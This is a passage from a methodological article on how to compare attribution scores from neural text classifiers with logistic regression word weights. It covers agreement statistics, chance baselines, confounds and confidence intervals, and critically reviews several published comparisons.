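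| Subjective or objective sentences | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Short review excerpts | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Questions | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Full film reviews | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

For the subjectivity data, agreement fell according to $\tau$ and rose according to $r$. For the full reviews it was the other way round.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, give a more theoretical reason to use Pearson's $r$. They study whether an open language model can stand in for a closed one for explaining the closed model's answers. If a linear transformation converts one model's internal representations into the other's and preserves the direction that determines the answer, then one model's attribution scores will be a constant multiple of the other's. The square of $r$ measures how much of the variation this relationship explains. In a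 comparison with regression weights, though, we should report $r$ itself, because squaring removes the sign and turns correlations of 0.7 and −0.7 both into 0.49.

Comparing ranks can also be useful. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that values from different attribution methods aren't directly comparable. A difference in units alone doesn't affect $r$, which stays the same if we multiply all the scores by a positive constant. But a curved relationship between the lists or an extreme score can lower $r$ even when the rankings agree closely. If the attribution score for *awful* were −5.5 instead of −0.55, $r$ would fall from 0.99 to 0.82, while $\rho$ would remain at 0.94.

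A high $r$ can also depend on very few words. In the 100-word example, we learn almost nothing from it about the other 96. That is fine if those words are noise, but if the network has learned weak, real effects for thousands of words, $\rho$ is a better test of whether the regression has learned them too.

A reasonable solution is to calculate $r$ for all the words and $\rho$ for the words with a substantial value in at least one list. Requiring a substantial value in both lists would exclude words that only one model relies on. Dropping the near-zero words still changes the correlation, so the report should give the threshold and the number of words left.

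A study can also combine the two approaches. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks the regions of each image by attribution score, averages each region's rank over many images, and calculates Pearson's correlation on the averages. Spearman's rho would rank these averages again, treating a tiny gap between two of them like a large one. The paper finds that both give similar trends, but Pearson's is slightly steadier when regions nearly tie.

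### Choosing k

Any overlap measure with a cutoff $k$ depends on the value of $k$. In the film-review example, the Jaccard overlap is 0, 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 for $k$ = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Someone could report perfect agreement or none by choosing $k$ after seeing the lists.

Researchers have used many different cutoffs $k$. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, list fixed values of 1, 2, 5, 6, 10 and 11, the last of which was a quarter of the average sentence length in one study. They tested the effect of changing $k$ on a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For pairs of attribution methods with low or moderate agreement, agreement rose as $k$ increased. Some of this rise is inevitable, because the overlap is always complete once $k$ reaches the number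 of words in the text.

Stricter measures can instead fall as $k$ rises. When Krishna and colleagues explained a network that predicts reoffending from seven features, rank agreement fell as $k$ rose. Brankovic and colleagues found an even sharper drop when they required the whole top-$k$ set to match. Across repeated runs, all the explanations of a patient's predicted deterioration had the same top feature 84% of the time, the same top two, in any order, 20% of the time, and the same top three less than 3% of the time.

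Kamp and colleagues propose choosing $k$ separately for each text and method. They set $k$ to the number of peaks in the scores, where a peak is a word that scores higher than both its neighbours and the text's average. This selected an average of 4.5 words for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while human annotators marked about four as important. Counting peaks raised the agreement of gradient times input with other methods by 0.10 compared with always using $k = 1$, but brought no improvement over fixed values above five.

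Counting peaks works only for comparisons within a text, because the words in a vocabulary list have no neighbours. For a list, we can choose $k$ by looking for a gap in the regression weights before seeing any attribution scores. In the example, the absolute weights fall from 0.8 for *slow* to 0.1 for the next word, which suggests $k = 4$. Real lists seldom have such a clear gap, so it's better to plot the overlap for a range of $k$.

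Agarwal and colleagues average over $k$ in OpenXAI. For each of Krishna and colleagues' top-$k$ measures, they plot the average value against $k$ and report the area under the curve. The published averages seem to cover only about the top quarter of the features, although the paper says they cover every possible $k$. With $n$ features, random scores should share $k/n$ of the top $k$ features with the regression coefficients, so for the 23 features in the home loan data, the average over all $k$ should be 0.52. Agarwal and colleagues report 0.149 for random scores, which is close to the 0.152 we'd expect if they had stopped at $k = 6$. For the income data, which have 13 features, they report 0.188, and stopping at $k = 4$ would give 0.192.

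### Comparison with shuffled labels

To find out how much agreement to expect by chance, we can randomly reassign the attribution scores to the words, recalculate the statistic and repeat this a few thousand times. This keeps both sets of numbers but breaks the link between them. With six words, we can instead compute the statistic for all 720 possible orders.

| Statistic | Value | Average after shuffling |
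|---|---:|---:|
| Pearson's $r$ | 0.99 | 0 |
| Spearman's $\rho$ | 0.94 | 0 |
| Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.87 | 0 |
| Same sign | 67% | 50% |
| Top-2 Jaccard | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Top-3 Jaccard | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Top-2 rank agreement | 0 | 0.17 |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The correlations are far above chance, since only six of the 720 orders give a $\rho$ of at least 0.94. The RBO of 0.87 is much weaker evidence of agreement, because two random orders of the same six words have an average RBO of 0.78. Half of all shuffles also give a top-3 Jaccard overlap of 0.5 or more. In the 100-word example, the expected $\rho$ of 0.12 isn't clearly above chance either, because $\rho$ has a standard deviation of about 0.10 across shuffled lists of that length.

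For $n$ words, the average rank agreement after shuffling is $1/n$, whatever the value of $k$. The random scores in OpenXAI come close to this, at 0.046 for the 23 features of the home loan data. SHAP and gradient times input did worse than random on this statistic, both scoring 0.029, but better than random on rank correlation with the coefficients, which was clearly positive for both.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) show in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* that chance levels are especially important when $k$ varies. Their agreement measure for two methods is $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is the Jaccard overlap, so it ranges from 0.5 for no shared words to 1 for identical sets. Average agreement was 0.61 when they chose $k$ by counting peaks. They first compared this with a chance level of 0.54, obtained by shuffling lists with 16% of the words marked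 as important. That chance level assumes a fixed $k$ of four, but counting peaks usually selects more words, which makes chance agreement more likely.

Kamp and colleagues then shuffled each method's scores within each sentence and counted the peaks again. Integrated gradients agreed no better with other methods (0.58 or 0.59) than with its own shuffled scores (0.60). When they raised the threshold for a peak by averaging only the positive scores in a text, every method agreed better with the other methods than with its own shuffled scores.

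### Controlling for word frequency

Two lists can also agree because both depend on word frequency. An L2 penalty pulls the weights of rare words towards zero, and sums of attribution scores are smaller for rare words. The absolute values in both lists may then rise with frequency even if the two models have learned nothing else in common. Shuffling doesn't reveal this because it also removes the link with frequency.

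Partial correlation estimates how strongly two lists correlate after we remove what a third variable, $z$, can predict linearly about each:

$$r_{wa\cdot z} = \frac{r_{wa}-r_{wz}\,r_{az}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{wz}^2)(1-r_{az}^2)}}$$

Suppose the absolute weights and the summed absolute scores have a correlation of 0.50. If their correlations with the logarithm of word frequency are 0.6 and 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.14, so most of the apparent agreement was due to frequency. We could instead shuffle scores only among words of similar frequency, which doesn't assume a linear relationship.

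Chlenski and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared two language models' answers to yes-or-no questions. The models' log-odds had an $r^2$ of 0.66 across all questions. When the questions were split by correct answer, the $r^2$ was 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other, so part of the original agreement arose because both models tended to answer correctly.

Controlling for frequency can also remove genuine agreement, because both models may really rely more on common words. It therefore makes sense to report the correlation with and without the control. The two correlations will often be similar for signed values, because common words can be either favourable or unfavourable.

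### The ceiling set by reliability

If either list is noisy, the correlation will be low even if the underlying word scores match perfectly. Reliability measures how well a list reproduces itself. If the errors in the two lists are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_w R_a}$$

where $R_w$ and $R_a$ are the reliabilities of the weights and the attribution scores. If these are 0.7 and 0.8, the square root is 0.75, which is the highest correlation we can expect. An observed correlation of 0.60 would then correspond to about 0.80 without the noise.

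This is a ceiling on the *expected* correlation, so the correlation in a particular sample can exceed it by chance. The observed value may also exceed it if the two lists share errors. For example, if we train the regression and average the attribution scores on the same reviews, one unusual review can push a word's value in the same direction in both lists. Using separate reviews avoids this.

We need to calculate reliability with the same statistic as agreement, because words with near-zero scores that change order between repeats can lower $\rho$ much more than $r$. The formula comes from the theory of Pearson's $r$ and is only a rough guide for ranks. It isn't suitable for top-$k$ overlap, where it's simpler to compare the overlap between the two lists with the overlap between two repeats of the same list.

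The noise we measure also depends on what we repeat. Recalculating LIME scores with a new random seed measures only LIME's sampling noise, and using new reviews adds noise from the choice of texts. Retraining produces a different network, whose scores may differ because it actually uses the words differently. If we want to explain one network, we shouldn't count those differences as noise.

### Confidence intervals

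A common way to get a confidence interval is to draw words from the list with replacement, recalculate the correlation and repeat. This shows how much the result depends on which words are in the list, but it treats each word's weight and score as exact. With 10,000 words, the 95% interval for a correlation near zero would extend only about 0.02 either side of the estimate, even if all the attribution scores came from 100 reviews and a different 100 could change thousands of them.

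The interval should therefore reflect the choice of texts too. In each repetition, we draw whole reviews with replacement from the regression's training set and refit the regression, as in the bootstrap check of its weights. We also draw reviews from the set used for attribution and recalculate the average scores. We then draw words from the two new lists and calculate the correlation. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the correlations gives an approximate interval.

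As with the weights, the unit to resample is the whole text. Chlenski and colleagues, for example, had 27,516 scores for sentence-sized segments from 3,270 prompts. They resampled the prompts 1,000 times, keeping each prompt's segments together. Their comparison used each segment's score directly, so they had no list of words to resample.

Resampling tends to lower the correlations because the redrawn reviews contain duplicates and so carry less information than the originals, which adds noise. If most of the resampled values are below the original one, the interval is probably too low. Drawing the same word twice also creates ties and makes top-$k$ overlap hard to interpret, so we should resample only the reviews when measuring overlap. We should also resample only the reviews if we care only about a fixed list of words.

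### What to report

For a comparison of word lists, it's best to report Pearson's $r$ for all shared words, and Spearman's rho for all shared words and again for only those with a substantial value in either list. The share of matching signs should cover only this smaller set, since the signs of values near zero are mostly noise. Jaccard overlap is useful when reported for a range of $k$, alongside its value after shuffling. Krishna and colleagues' rank agreement adds little unless exact positions matter. For comparisons within texts, we can calculate the same statistics for each text and report their distribution as well as the average.

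Each statistic should be reported with an interval that accounts for variation in the choice of texts, and a correlation should also be reported with the reliabilities of both lists. The results should include the number of words and texts, how ties were treated, and whether words were ranked by signed or absolute values. Using signed or absolute values makes a difference even for the six film-review words, where $\rho$ is 0.94 for the signed values and 0.87 for the absolute ones. A scatter plot of the two lists, with the most extreme words labelled, shows whether a high $r$ comes from hundreds of words or only from *great* and *awful*.

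## What published comparisons have found

The simplest comparison between separate models would correlate a logistic regression's word weights with aggregated attribution scores from a network trained on the same labels. Five published studies come close, but each replaces the logistic regression with another kind of classifier, takes its reference list from word counts, or uses a paragraph of prose as the explanation. Agreement in these studies ranges from about chance to moderate, and can depend more on how the researchers computed the scores than on which network they explained.

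### Linear weights and neural networks

In 2019, Lai and colleagues took their linear weights from a support vector machine (SVM), which gives each word one weight, as logistic regression does, but chooses the weights to separate the two classes by as wide a margin as possible. They also trained XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees, and two neural networks, BERT and an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time). The three datasets were 12,000 Yelp reviews, a set of single sentences with sentiment labels, and a mix of 1,200 genuine and fake reviews. BERT was more accurate than the SVM on the Yelp reviews (95.5% against 92.3%), and the gap was much wider on the single sentences (92.2% against 80.8%).

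Each model has a built-in measure of importance. The SVM uses the absolute weight, and the two networks use attention, the weights with which a network averages information from different words. Lai and colleagues also computed LIME and SHAP scores for every model. For each text, they ranked the words by absolute score and measured the Jaccard overlap between top-$k$ sets, with $k$ up to 10, or 5 for single sentences. With every method, the SVM and XGBoost shared more top words with each other than with the networks. On the single sentences, the top words by built-in score for XGBoost and the LSTM overlapped less than random sets of words for $k$ = 1 and 2.

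The paper prints the top ten words for one favourable review of a burrito restaurant, so we can calculate a few overlaps ourselves. The review has about 55 distinct words, so two random sets of ten would share 1.8 words on average, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.10. The table gives the number of shared words, with the Jaccard overlap in brackets.

| SVM compared with | Built-in scores for both | LIME scores for both | SVM weights, LIME for the other model |
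|---|---:|---:|---:|
| XGBoost | 6 (0.43) | 7 (0.54) | 6 (0.43) |
| LSTM | 5 (0.33) | 6 (0.43) | 4 (0.25) |
| BERT | 1 (0.05) | 3 (0.18) | 2 (0.11) |

The last column is closest to the usual check, and BERT's overlap there is about what we'd expect by chance. Lai and colleagues don't report this pairing for their full data, because they never vary both the method and the model at once. We can't tell from a single review how common such a low overlap is.

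Some of the disagreement comes from LIME. When LIME explains the SVM itself, so that both lists describe the same model, its top ten words for this review include only five of the ten with the largest weights. LIME takes probabilities as input, but this SVM gave only labels, so Lai and colleagues supplied 0.999 for one label and 0.001 for the other. Deleting a word therefore changes the output only if it changes the label, which makes small contributions hard to detect. They also used 1,000 shortened versions of the review for each explanation, a fifth of LIME's default. The LIME list includes *the* and *and*, which occur several times in the review, so the mismatch may also partly reflect the difference between a word's weight and its contribution.

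Several of Lai and colleagues' hypotheses failed. They expected models to agree most on the top-ranked words, but overlap was not much higher for small $k$. They also expected more overlap on texts to which two models gave the same label. But for the fake reviews, the SVM and the LSTM had less overlap when they agreed on the label than when they disagreed, whichever method supplied the scores, so two classifiers can evidently reach the same label through different words.

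Overlap was also lower in longer texts. Part of this is probably due to chance, since two random sets of ten words share fewer words on average when they are drawn from a longer text.

### When the method matters more than the network

LIME's scores were more similar across models than the models' built-in scores were. Lai and colleagues suggest this is because LIME depends only on a model's outputs. But LIME and SHAP didn't agree especially well with each other on the same model. Agreement between methods was lowest for the neural networks, and for BERT on the fake reviews it was close to chance.

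Geng and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022 when they built lists of words with sentiment and emotion scores, using three collections of reviews and five sets of texts labelled by emotion. Their networks included DistilBERT and RoBERTa, two variants of BERT. They scored words with masking, which replaces a word with a blank token and records the change in output, and with Partition SHAP, which assigns credit to clusters of words before dividing it among the individual words.

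They also made a baseline list without a network. They tried correlating each word's count with the label and fitting a logistic regression on TF-IDF inputs, then kept the better result. This baseline is therefore the closest match in the five studies to the reference list in the film-review example. The table gives average Pearson correlations between the lists.

| List from the network | With the word-count baseline | With the other method, same network | With the same method, other network |
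|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DistilBERT, SHAP | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| DistilBERT, masking | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| RoBERTa, SHAP | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa, masking | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

SHAP scores for DistilBERT correlate at 0.63 with SHAP scores for RoBERTa, but at only 0.22 with masking scores for DistilBERT. They also correlate better with the baseline, which involves no neural network, than with the masking scores. If correlation with the baseline were the test of faithfulness, SHAP would score about three times as high as masking on both networks. But masking directly measures how the output changes when a word is removed, so its low correlation with the baseline doesn't prove that it misdescribes the network.

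A researcher who used only SHAP would conclude that transformers follow word counts moderately well, while one who used only masking would find almost no connection. We can't tell from these correlations which method is right.

### Weak correlations and similar top words

In 2022, Jacobs-Harukawa compared attribution scores with two established word scores: the log-odds ratio and the z-score that Monroe and colleagues developed for Senate speeches. Neither word score comes from a trained classifier, so this is a separate-model comparison only in a loose sense. The network was a version of RoBERTa trained to tell which candidate had placed a Facebook advertisement. The data included 527 advertisements for Donald Trump and Joe Biden, and 829 for Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren.

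He computed integrated gradients from a baseline of blank tokens and averaged each word's scores within one candidate's own advertisements. Each pair of candidates therefore has two attribution lists. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Lists compared | Trump and Biden | Warren and Sanders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Log-odds ratio and z-score | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Attribution for Trump or Warren, and log-odds ratio | 0.41 | 0.35 |
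| Attribution for Trump or Warren, and z-score | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Attribution for Biden or Sanders, and log-odds ratio | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| Attribution for Biden or Sanders, and z-score | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| The two attribution lists | −0.47 | −0.24 |

The negative correlations are expected, because the log-odds ratio and z-score are positive for words typical of Trump or Warren, while the attribution scores for Biden and Sanders are positive for words typical of those two candidates. The weak correlations all have the expected sign too, although Jacobs-Harukawa sees no fixed pattern in them.

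The last row helps us judge how weak they are. With two candidates, a word that counts towards Sanders should count equally against Warren, so if every word had a constant effect, the two attribution lists would have a correlation of −1. The correlation was −0.24. The Warren list agreed better with the log-odds ratio than with the Sanders list. *McConnell* was among the ten highest-scoring words for both candidates, which would be impossible with a single signed weight per word. Either the classifier uses some words differently in the two campaigns or the averages are too noisy to compare, and with so few advertisements both seem likely.

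At the top of the lists, the results look different. Here are the ten highest-ranked words for Warren when the comparison is with Sanders:

| Score | Top ten words |
|---|---|
| Log-odds ratio | Elizabeth, host, process, Warren, bank, rule, grow, lucky, winner, guest |
| z-score | chip, grassroots, Elizabeth, or, she, movement, Warren, plan, big, whatever |
| Integrated gradients | Warren, Elizabeth, impeachment, electability, chip, grassroots, review, McConnell, justice, corruption |

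Integrated gradients share four of these words with the z-score and two with the log-odds ratio. The log-odds ratio and z-score share only two, although their rank correlation over the whole vocabulary is 0.86. The same happens with the other three candidates, where the log-odds ratio and z-score share one or two top words, while the attribution list shares two with the log-odds ratio and two or three with the z-score. Only the printed z-score lists can contain words that a single campaign used, which may have reduced the overlap a little. Whether attribution scores look like the outlier therefore depends on whether we compare all the words or just the top ten.

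Jacobs-Harukawa considers the attribution lists sensible in their own right. Trump's lists, for example, include words of legitimacy or grandeur such as *official*, *great* and *huge* under all three scores. He also trained a new classifier on only the highest-scoring tenth of each advertisement's tokens, and it was no less accurate than the one trained on the full texts. This suggests that the scores contain real information about the candidate. However, the test is too lenient if he computed the scores towards the correct candidate, because the selection would then favour words that reveal who that is.

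### Better word lists, by different standards

Some studies test which list of word scores is better rather than how well two lists agree. Geng and colleagues tested how well each list could classify texts from collections not used to build it, including song lyrics and dialogue. They averaged the scores of the words in each text and used a small logistic regression to turn the average into a label. They also asked people whether the words with the most extreme scores in each list were related to the sentiment. The table gives the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, and the share of words that people judged related to the sentiment, counting only words that occurred at least five times.

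| Source of the list | F1 on other collections | Reasonable sentiment words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word-count baseline | 0.598 | 32.9% |
| SVM on word vectors | 0.684 | 59.5% |
| Small neural network on word vectors | 0.654 | 63.7% |
| LSTM, attention | 0.609 | 59.7% |
| DistilBERT, masking | 0.650 | 56.2% |
| DistilBERT, SHAP | 0.641 | 35.4% |
| RoBERTa, masking | 0.617 | 35.4% |
| RoBERTa, SHAP | 0.649 | 35.8% |

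Geng and colleagues conclude that models that ignore context produce word lists that generalise better and make more sense to people. This holds for the SVM, whose list did significantly better on other collections than any transformer list. But the small network's lead over both DistilBERT lists and over RoBERTa with SHAP was not statistically significant.

Ignoring context can't be the whole explanation either, because the word-count baseline also ignores it and came last on both measures. The SVM and the small network took the average of pretrained word vectors as input. These vectors place words with similar uses close together, so both models could give a sensible score to a word they had hardly seen in training. The shared vectors probably also explain why the two models' lists have a correlation of 0.88.

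The transformers themselves generalised best. RoBERTa had an F1 of 0.768 on other collections, but its word lists reached only 0.617 and 0.649. Replacing the SVM with a word list lowered F1 only from 0.687 to 0.684. RoBERTa's larger drop roughly indicates how much of its ability depends on context that a single score per word can't represent, although poor attribution scores may also have contributed.

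In 2024, Dvořáčková and colleagues put regression weights themselves to the test. They used the regression described earlier, which predicts from the words of an abstract whether a biomedical paper will attract many citations. They compared it with a second logistic regression whose inputs were the average of the word vectors in the abstract. To score a word, they ran this second regression on an imaginary abstract containing only that word. If $\lambda(w)$ is the resulting log-odds, an abstract $A$ with $N$ words has log-odds of

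$$\lambda(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\lambda(w_\ell)$$

The word scores exactly reproduce the prediction of the model they come from, which Dvořáčková and colleagues call perfect fidelity. This happens because the averaging and the log-odds are both linear, so it wouldn't hold for a transformer such as BERT.

For each word, Dvořáčková and colleagues calculated what share of the papers containing it were highly cited in 2021, and used these shares as the reference for both models. They then correlated the shares with the scores of each model's 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring words. The scores based on word vectors had a higher Pearson correlation than the regression weights, and the researchers treat this as evidence that the vector-based scores are better explanations.

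There are several reasons to doubt that conclusion:

- They didn't use the weights directly but converted them to odds ratios, $e^w$. All negative weights end up between 0 and 1, and the resulting curve can lower a Pearson correlation.
- The two correlations cover different words, since each model supplied its own 200.
- The share of highly cited papers treats each word in isolation, while a regression weight holds the other words fixed. A suppressor word would look like an error even if the regression really used it.

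The word-level regression may also have overfit its training papers. Dvořáčková and colleagues tested their models on the most-cited and least-cited papers and measured how often a highly cited paper received a higher score than a little-cited one (0.5 is chance). For papers from 2019 and 2020, the word-level regression achieved 0.93 when the test included its training papers but only 0.65 on new ones. The regression on word vectors achieved 0.83 in both tests.

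Dvořáčková and colleagues compared explanations for the regression on word vectors more directly, using a deletion test. They removed up to ten words in order of importance, measured the change in predicted probability and summarised it as the area under a curve. Their own importance scores gave an area of 0.50, compared with 0.48 for averaged LIME scores, 0.33 for SHAP scores and zero for random deletion.

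This test also included the only surrogate in the five studies, a decision tree trained to imitate the regression's probabilities from TF-IDF inputs. The tree accounted for 89% of the variation in those probabilities on test papers, but its list of important words scored only 0.27, so a good imitation evidently doesn't guarantee a good list. The low score may, however, reflect how the tree ranks words, since its importance scores have no sign and add up over all the papers a word helps to sort. The weights of a logistic regression surrogate could have scored higher.

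### When the explanation is prose

In *Framework for Machine Evaluation of Reasoning Completeness in Large Language Models*, Patil (2025) first described his comparison of DeepSeek-R1's written justifications with a separately trained logistic regression. He later revised the paper and renamed it *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*. In both versions, the regression uses TF-IDF values for single words and two-word phrases. For each text, he takes the five most influential words or phrases and divides them into those that support a label and those that contradict it. Coverage is the share of each group that appears in the justification.

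These are the average coverages in the revised version, where different forms of a word count as a match:

| Texts | Supporting words, correct label | Supporting words, wrong label | Contradicting words, correct label | Contradicting words, wrong label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Encyclopedia-style entries | 0.515 | 0.302 | 0.120 | 0.211 |
| News articles | 0.534 | 0.472 | 0.154 | 0.247 |
| Film reviews | 0.277 | 0.212 | 0.130 | 0.198 |

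When DeepSeek-R1 chose the correct label, its justification mentioned more supporting words and fewer contradicting words. The pattern also appeared when Patil used an SVM instead of logistic regression, or looked at three or seven words instead of five. For film reviews, the 95% interval for the difference in supporting words was 0.051 to 0.079, so the difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Patil attributes the lower coverage in film reviews to reviewers spreading sentiment over many words and phrases.

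The paper gives no chance level, so it is hard to say whether 0.277 is low. A long justification will mention some of the five words anyway, especially if it quotes the review. The coverage of five other words from the same text would be a useful baseline.

The difference between correct and wrong labels may also result largely from the study's design. If DeepSeek-R1 labels a business story as sport, it will justify that label with whatever sporting words the story contains, and those words count against the business label in the regression. Any explanation that supports the chosen label would produce the same pattern, whether or not it is faithful. The finding would be more surprising if "contradicting" meant contradicting DeepSeek-R1's chosen label. Patil describes the term in one place as opposing the predicted label and in another as opposing the true one.

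The revised version adds a masking test on the news articles to check whether DeepSeek-R1 responds to the words that the regression relies on. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.75% after Patil removed supporting words, 85.37% after he removed random words and 87.68% after he removed contradicting words.

Removing supporting words had a small effect. Compared with random removal, it turned 276 correct labels into wrong ones and 230 wrong labels into correct ones, a net loss of 46 correct labels out of roughly 7,400 articles. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. News stories probably contain enough other words about their topic to make up for the missing ones.

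Removing contradicting words has a much clearer effect, correcting 270 labels and making 98 correct ones wrong. But if these words contradict the *true* label, choosing them requires knowing the right answer, and removing evidence against the right answer should help almost any classifier. The test also removes the same words regardless of what DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its justification, so it can show that the regression's words influence the label, but not that the justification describes this influence correctly.

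Patil made a broader claim in the first version, promising "new insights into the faithfulness of LLM explanations". That version also included short texts with 27 emotion labels and a neutral one, and Patil described the difference between correct and wrong labels as consistent across all four datasets. For the emotion texts, however, coverage of contradicting words was slightly higher when the label was correct (0.251 compared with 0.249). The gap was wider when only exact matches counted (0.374 compared with 0.353) and when small spelling differences were allowed (0.441 compared with 0.388). In the revision, Patil leaves out the emotion texts and claims only that the justifications align with evidence from an outside model, which better describes what the method measures.

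### Why the results can't be pooled

| Study | What it compares | Closest version of the check | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | SVM weights with attention in an LSTM and BERT | Separate model | Top-$k$ Jaccard within texts | Lower than between the SVM and XGBoost |
| Jacobs-Harukawa | Word-count scores with integrated gradients from RoBERTa | Separate, but with no reference model | Spearman over a word list | 0.18 to 0.41, ignoring sign |
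| Geng and colleagues | Word-count baseline with SHAP and masking scores from two transformers | Separate, partly with no reference model | Pearson over a word list | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| Dvořáčková and colleagues | Regression weights and word-vector scores with citation rates | None; both lists are on trial | Pearson over 200 words per model | Higher for word-vector scores |
| Patil | Regression's top five words with DeepSeek-R1's justifications | Separate model | Coverage within texts | 0.28 to 0.53 for supporting words and correct labels |

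An average of these results would have no clear meaning, because the statistics respond differently to text length, unimportant words and extreme scores. Coverage also doesn't penalize a justification for mentioning words outside the top five. Converting the results to one scale wouldn't help, because attention, SHAP scores and prose are different kinds of explanation.

The studies also don't report how closely their word lists match lists computed from new texts, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement is noise. Geng and colleagues released their word lists, and Lai and colleagues released their code, so other researchers could calculate the same statistics for both studies and add a word-level logistic regression as the reference.

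## What high agreement shows

When attribution scores correlate strongly with the regression weights, say at 0.9, people usually conclude that the scores are faithful to the network. Let $w$ be the regression weights, $a$ the aggregated attribution scores and $g$ the network's actual word effects, such as the average change in its log-odds when a word is present. (The argument works for any definition of $g$ that gives one number per word.) Faithfulness concerns $r_{ag}$, the correlation between $a$ and $g$, but the comparison measures $r_{aw}$, the correlation between $a$ and $w$, so the conclusion assumes that a high $r_{aw}$ implies a high $r_{ag}$.

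A high $r_{aw}$ supports a high $r_{ag}$ only if $g$ resembles $w$, meaning that the network uses words much as the regression does. In the same-model test this is true by design, because the regression is the model being explained. The separate-model comparison has to assume it, which is awkward because people compute attribution scores to find out how the network uses words.

### How much one correlation says about another

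If we know $r_{aw}$ and $r_{gw}$, we can work out which values of $r_{ag}$ are possible. The three correlations form a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & r_{aw} & r_{ag}\\ r_{aw} & 1 & r_{gw}\\ r_{ag} & r_{gw} & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant can't be negative, because some weighted sum of the three lists would then have a negative variance. Writing out the determinant gives

$$1 + 2\,r_{aw}r_{gw}r_{ag} - r_{aw}^2 - r_{gw}^2 - r_{ag}^2 \ge 0$$

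This is a quadratic inequality in $r_{ag}$, and its solution is that $r_{ag}$ lies within

$$r_{aw}r_{gw} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{aw}^2)(1-r_{gw}^2)}$$

| $r_{aw}$ (measured) | $r_{gw}$ (assumed) | Lowest $r_{ag}$ | Highest $r_{ag}$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

If logistic regression weights correlate at 0.8 with both the attribution scores and the network's word effects, the scores and the effects can still be only weakly related to each other. *when is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that two equal correlations guarantee a positive third only if they exceed about 0.71. *Quasi-Triangle Inequality for Absolute Correlation Distance* (Dubrovskiy, 2022) proves a result that gives a useful rule for strong correlations: the third falls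 short of 1 by at most twice the combined shortfall of the other two. Two correlations of 0.95 therefore guarantee that the third is at least 0.8.

In the last two rows, very high agreement is evidence against the attribution scores. If $r_{gw}$ is 0.5, perfectly faithful scores would equal $g$ and correlate with the regression weights at 0.5. Scores that correlate with the weights at 0.9 must therefore differ from $g$, and as that correlation rises further, their highest possible correlation with $g$ falls.

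For example, suppose again that the network has wrongly learned to treat *slow*, one of the six film-review words, as favourable. The word's real effect is 0.25, but its reported score is −0.25, and the other five scores are exactly right. Correcting the score for *slow* would make the scores match the network perfectly, but it would lower their correlation with the regression weights from 0.99 to 0.87.

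The proof in *when is correlation transitive* splits $a$ and $g$ into a part that $w$ predicts and a remainder. This turns the range into an exact formula:

$$r_{ag} = r_{aw}r_{gw} + r_{ag\cdot w}\sqrt{(1-r_{aw}^2)(1-r_{gw}^2)}$$

Here $r_{ag\cdot w}$ is the partial correlation, which measures whether the attribution scores match the network's behavior where the network differs from the regression. This is what we most want to know about an attribution method, and we cannot learn it from $r_{aw}$.

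The post also shows that if the lists are otherwise unrelated, the best guess for $r_{ag}$ is the product $r_{aw}r_{gw}$, or 0.64 for two correlations of 0.8. That guess is probably too low for a method that examines the network, but it is about right for one that returns the regression weights with random noise added.

### A scorer that ignores the network

Attribution scores can agree well with the regression weights even if they don't depend on the network. For example, a program could accept a network as input, never run it, and return log-odds ratios based on how often each word occurs in favourable and unfavourable reviews. These scores would agree well with the regression weights because both describe the same labelled reviews, but they would be the same whatever the network computed.

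Such a program could easily beat real attribution methods. In the campaign advertisements that Jacobs-Harukawa studied, the two word-count scores agreed with each other much more closely than RoBERTa's attribution scores did with either. A second regression trained on different reviews from the same source would also score well, limited only by the reliability of the weights.

Real methods can come close to a program like this. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some methods for explaining image classifiers give similar results whatever the network has learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that these methods had performed very well on other measures of quality.

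Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o's answer to a yes-or-no question. On the one-third of questions where Qwen's own answer depended most clearly on one sentence, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for random choice. But a simple count of overlapping words, which uses neither model, was right 63% of the time, so Qwen's accuracy is weaker evidence that the two models work alike than the comparison with random choice suggests.

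### Do similar predictions imply similar word effects?

One argument for assuming that $g$ resembles $w$ is that the two classifiers' predictions often agree. If the network and the regression give the same label to 90% of reviews, it seems reasonable that they rely on the same words.

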